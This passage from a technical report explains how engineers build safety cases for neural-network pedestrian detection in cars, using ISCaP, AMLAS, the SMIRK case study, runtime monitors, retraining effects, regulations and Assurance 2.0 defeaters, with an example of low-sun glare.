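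Their own template, ISCaP, supplies the missing steps. It starts from a limit on the rate of crashes caused by misperceptions and works down to miss rates in single images, which testers can measure. The middle of the argument multiplies crash rate, misperception rate and scenario rate. Because every step is a calculation, the limit on crashes must be correct if the measured limits and the assumptions are.

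Engineers can work through this structure in either direction. They can start with a budget for the number of crashes they will accept and divide it among the hazards, which sets a requirement on the network for each hazard. Or they can start with the measured miss rates and find which condition uses most of the budget.

The formula that connects single images to dangerous sequences may differ between conditions. Salay and colleagues suggest that rain may disturb each image independently. Glare from low sun can hide a pedestrian for several seconds, so its effects on successive images are not independent. The example car's engineers should therefore count dangerous misses in whole encounters, as in claim 2.

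For crashes that no listed hazard covers, Salay and colleagues propose an allowance based on a US list of situations that precede crashes. The list covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, so the allowance is based on the remaining 0.6%. They acknowledge that this applies data about human drivers to automated cars. For a DNN, 0.6% may be far too low, since few human drivers would repeatedly lose track of which way a pedestrian was walking, as Uber's software did in Tempe. Engineers would also have to convert this share of crashes into a crash rate before adding it to the total.

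### The six stages of AMLAS

ISCaP does not cover how engineers show that the measured miss rates are trustworthy. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for this, which combines reusable argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence. AMLAS is for networks that developers train on labelled data before use, and the safety work runs in parallel with development, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023).

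The table shows where the low-sun failures could enter each stage.

| Stage | Work | Possible effect of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decide what the network must contribute to the car's safety | The engineers reconsider whether the ODD should include low sun |
| 2. Requirements | Set measurable requirements for the network | They add a limit on misses in glare |
| 3. Data | Specify and collect training and test data | They find that the training set has too few low-sun images |
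| 4. Training | Train the network and test it on internal data | Developers group the failures, look for causes and retrain |
| 5. Verification | Test the network on data that had no influence on its training | The failures stop the release |
| 6. Deployment | Put the network into the car and test the whole system | Engineers record the known weakness so that other parts of the car can allow for it |

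Most of the methods for grouping and explaining failures belong in stage 4. Developers can study internal test images as often as they like, but once they use a verification image to improve the network, that image can no longer serve as independent evidence, and the testers need new images.

Chen and colleagues criticise AMLAS for focusing on the period before release and relying on manual work. AMLAS supports monitoring after release but does not fully cover systems that continue to learn in use.

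### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues applied all six stages to the part of SMIRK that recognises pedestrians. They produced the 34 documents and data sets that AMLAS prescribes and published the complete argument with the code. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people outside the York group.

The argument starts with the requirement that the whole system brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues derived from this that the recognition component must recognise pedestrians whom the radar detects as less than four seconds away, and must reject objects that do not resemble the training data. These two requirements lead to numerical limits and to requirements for the data. For example, the images must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m, and the labelled boxes may be at most 10% larger than necessary.

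The developers trained a small YOLO network and added an out-of-distribution monitor, which detects inputs unlike the training data. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It learned to do this on the training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the object is unfamiliar. When the YOLO network detects a pedestrian, the monitor reconstructs the area inside the bounding box and discards the detection if the error is too large. The monitor works only for objects at least 10 m away because it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at shorter distances.

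The independent testers, from another company, used 208,884 images of cubes, pyramids and the three human figures reserved for the final check.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
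| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component makes more false detections than the requirements allow. Adding the monitor corrects this but makes the component miss far more pedestrians. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with the monitor meets all the requirements, but they tested the last requirement against a limit of 3%. The requirement as written allows only 1%, and the component with the monitor does not meet that limit.

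The results also differ between groups of pedestrians. The next table gives the share of pedestrians missed at all distances unless stated otherwise.

| Group | Network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Within 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| At the edge of the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Businesswoman | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |

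Borg and colleagues examined the child more closely because of its high miss rate. Most of the misses occurred more than 80 m away, where the numerical requirements do not apply. The miss rate within 50 m was only 0.8%.

The construction worker is the greater problem. The monitor discarded 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 m, and 2,546 of them were of him. He appears in roughly 29,000 images at that distance, so the component missed him in about 9% of them. The average miss rate for everyone within 50 m meets the 7% limit, but his does not. The monitor had learned from three figures in ordinary clothes, so it probably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar.

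The effect on braking may be smaller than this suggests, because one accepted detection is enough to start the brakes. Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters, four of them with the construction worker, and it braked at the first opportunity in every one. Two of the 25 ended in collisions because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m ahead of the car. The system never braked for the simple shapes. But once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so the car would not brake for the worker at all if the monitor rejected him in the first image.

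Borg and colleagues claim sufficient evidence only for this component in this simulator. They warn readers never to use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not systematically analysed how the argument would apply to one. They note that the simulator's images vary little apart from moving clouds, and that all the pedestrians have the same radar signature while the shapes have a simpler one. More realistic signatures might have changed the system test results. The safety case contains no claim about low sun, because SMIRK's ODD requires the sun to be overhead.

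### Choosing a countermeasure

The engineers of the example car cannot assume an overhead sun. They have four main options.

| Countermeasure | Evidence needed | Main weakness in low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the network | New tests under every condition | Training cannot restore detail lost in glare |
| Take low sun out of the ODD | Tests showing that the car recognises low sun and that drivers respond to its warning | People still cross in front of the car |
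| Monitor the network at run time | Rates of missed and false alarms, and tests showing that the response comes in time | The monitor may depend on the same blinded camera |
| Add a different sensor | Its failure rate when the network fails, and its effect on ghost braking | The new sensor has weaknesses of its own |

Retraining is the obvious choice if the pedestrian is still visible in the images but the training set contained too few similar images. Fahmy and colleagues improved performance this way, using targeted simulated images.

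Restricting the ODD works best for a function that the car can keep switched off, such as automated motorway driving. Even then, the car has to detect the conditions correctly, or the function may switch on outside its ODD, as in Abbaspour and colleagues' example of hands-off driving. The example car's emergency braking is always on, so excluding low sun from the ODD would not reduce misses. Borg and colleagues found that an autoencoder that processes the whole image showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog. A similar monitor might detect glare and warn the driver.

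SMIRK's final monitor would not help with low sun, because it examines only the pedestrians the network has already detected. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a different kind of monitor, which checks the network's output against a written rule that any pedestrian less than 30 m ahead must have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. They ran a YOLO network in a driving simulator through 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people.

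The network broke the rule in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of them. In one of those 29, the car turned a corner into a low sun and the network missed a nearby pedestrian in 12 consecutive images. The monitor detected that a person it had been tracking had disappeared. In the two failures the monitor missed, the network had classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue.

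With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% per scenario. The tests also measured only whether the monitor raised an alarm, not whether the car avoided a collision. For the example car, the greatest limitation is that the monitor flagged the missing pedestrian only because the network had detected him before the glare. If the car is already driving into the sun when a man steps onto the road, the monitor has no earlier detection to compare with.

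Radar does not depend on visible light, so it is the strongest of the four options against glare. The engineers could also retrain the network. Retraining would reduce the number of cases that depend on the radar alone, but it would affect the evidence they have already collected.

### Why retraining makes test results stale

Retraining can change every weight in the network, so an improvement in low sun may come with new misses elsewhere. A test of 10,000 encounters might show 20 dangerous misses both before and after retraining, but with 20 different people missed. The results from before retraining therefore apply only to the old network. The 72 radar tests have the same limitation, because the engineers chose those situations based on the old network's failures.

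Some of the work does not have to be repeated. With ISCaP, the structure of the argument and the exposure figures stay the same, and the higher limits follow automatically from the new miss rates. Salay and colleagues point out that the test data do not depend on the network either, but this is true only if the developers have not used those data to choose new training images.

Testing successive versions of the network also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Suppose ten versions all have a true rate of one dangerous miss in 100 low-sun encounters, so none is better than the limit in claim 2. Each has a 2.5% chance of completing 368 encounters without a dangerous miss. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 22%. Engineers should therefore record every attempt in the safety case and keep some test data sealed for the version they intend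 to release.

Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on perception for vehicles. They conclude that software updates outpace validation and that written requirements no longer match what the network does. New sensors cause similar problems, because a change in resolution or range affects the software that combines their data. The interviews do not show how common these problems are across the industry, since most of the participants worked in Sweden.

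A carmaker that buys its perception network may not control the updates to it. Lee and colleagues warn that the owner of an AI system cannot treat the tested version as fixed if a supplier can change the model without notice. They are mainly concerned with large language models, but the carmaker should also have its supplier announce every change.

### What standards and regulators require

Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends following its guidance whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model and the risk comes from the model's behaviour. Under its clause on the assurance argument, developers should connect the safety requirements for the AI system with evidence about its data, training, tests and operation. Hodge and colleagues observe that the document sets out what developers must achieve but not how to verify it. They propose using simulated scenarios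 and their results as part of this evidence.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a US standard for evaluating autonomous products. It centres the evaluation on the safety case and lists topics and pitfalls that the argument must address. It does not prescribe a technology or an acceptable crash rate. It requires an independent assessment and calls for developers to monitor indicators that would show after release that a claim is wrong. For the low-sun argument, one indicator could be how often the radar starts the braking when the network has not detected anyone. The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so the example car is outside its scope, but the car's engineers could still use the lists.

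Neither document is law, but the example car would have to meet the legal rules for emergency braking, such as UN Regulation No. 152, which the EU and Japan apply. This regulation sets track tests and requires the manufacturer to document the safety concept of the electronics. During the tests, testers must not drive towards or away from a low sun, so a car could pass without being tested in the condition that causes most of the example car's dangerous misses.

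Regulators ask for more when the car drives itself. EU rules from 2022 require manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to submit their safety concept and let authorities audit how they manage safety. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the government plans to bring it fully into effect in the second half of 2027. US federal law doesn't require a safety case before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards, as it has with Tesla's driving software.

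The UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, scheduled a vote on global rules for automated driving systems for June 2026. The draft requires a safety case, an audited safety management system, tests and reports on vehicles in use. A new UN regulation normally takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies the participating countries. Even if the vote took place on schedule, the rules could not take effect before about the beginning of 2027, so they do not yet bind manufacturers as of October 2026. The rules are for systems that perform the whole driving task, so they would not apply to the example car's emergency braking.

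### Confirmation bias and defeaters

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Critics of safety cases see this confirmation bias as a basic flaw of the method. A well-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades. Chen and colleagues observe that engineers sometimes use GSN only to document decisions they have already made.

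Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is intended to counter this. It requires engineers to record defeaters, which are reasons a claim or a step in the argument could be wrong, and either refute each one with evidence or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. The low-sun argument might have the following defeaters.

| Defeater | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The radar misses people next to parked vans | 3 | Open until the engineers have tested it |
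| The encounters took place before the last retraining | 2 | Confirmed, so claim 2 has no valid evidence |
| The glare came from a dirty windscreen, not the sun | 1 | Refuted by tests with a clean windscreen |
| The sun is low more often on some commuters' routes | 4 | Accepted as a remaining risk for the average driver, with a separate calculation for those routes |

Assurance 2.0 also limits the steps of an argument to five kinds, so that reviewers know what to check. Engineers can make a claim more specific, replace it with an equivalent one, divide it into smaller claims, calculate a result or introduce evidence. Turning "acceptable" into "at most 60 dangerous misses per million encounters" is a step of the first kind. It needs a side claim, a separate statement that justifies the step. Here the side claim is that 60 is a reasonable limit.

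Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's unsolved problems. A team that believes in its system may write down only the defeaters it can easily refute. The company can reduce this risk by having people with no stake in the release date write the defeaters and asking them to look for groups that fail even though the average passes. In SMIRK's case, such reviewers could have found the construction worker in the published results.
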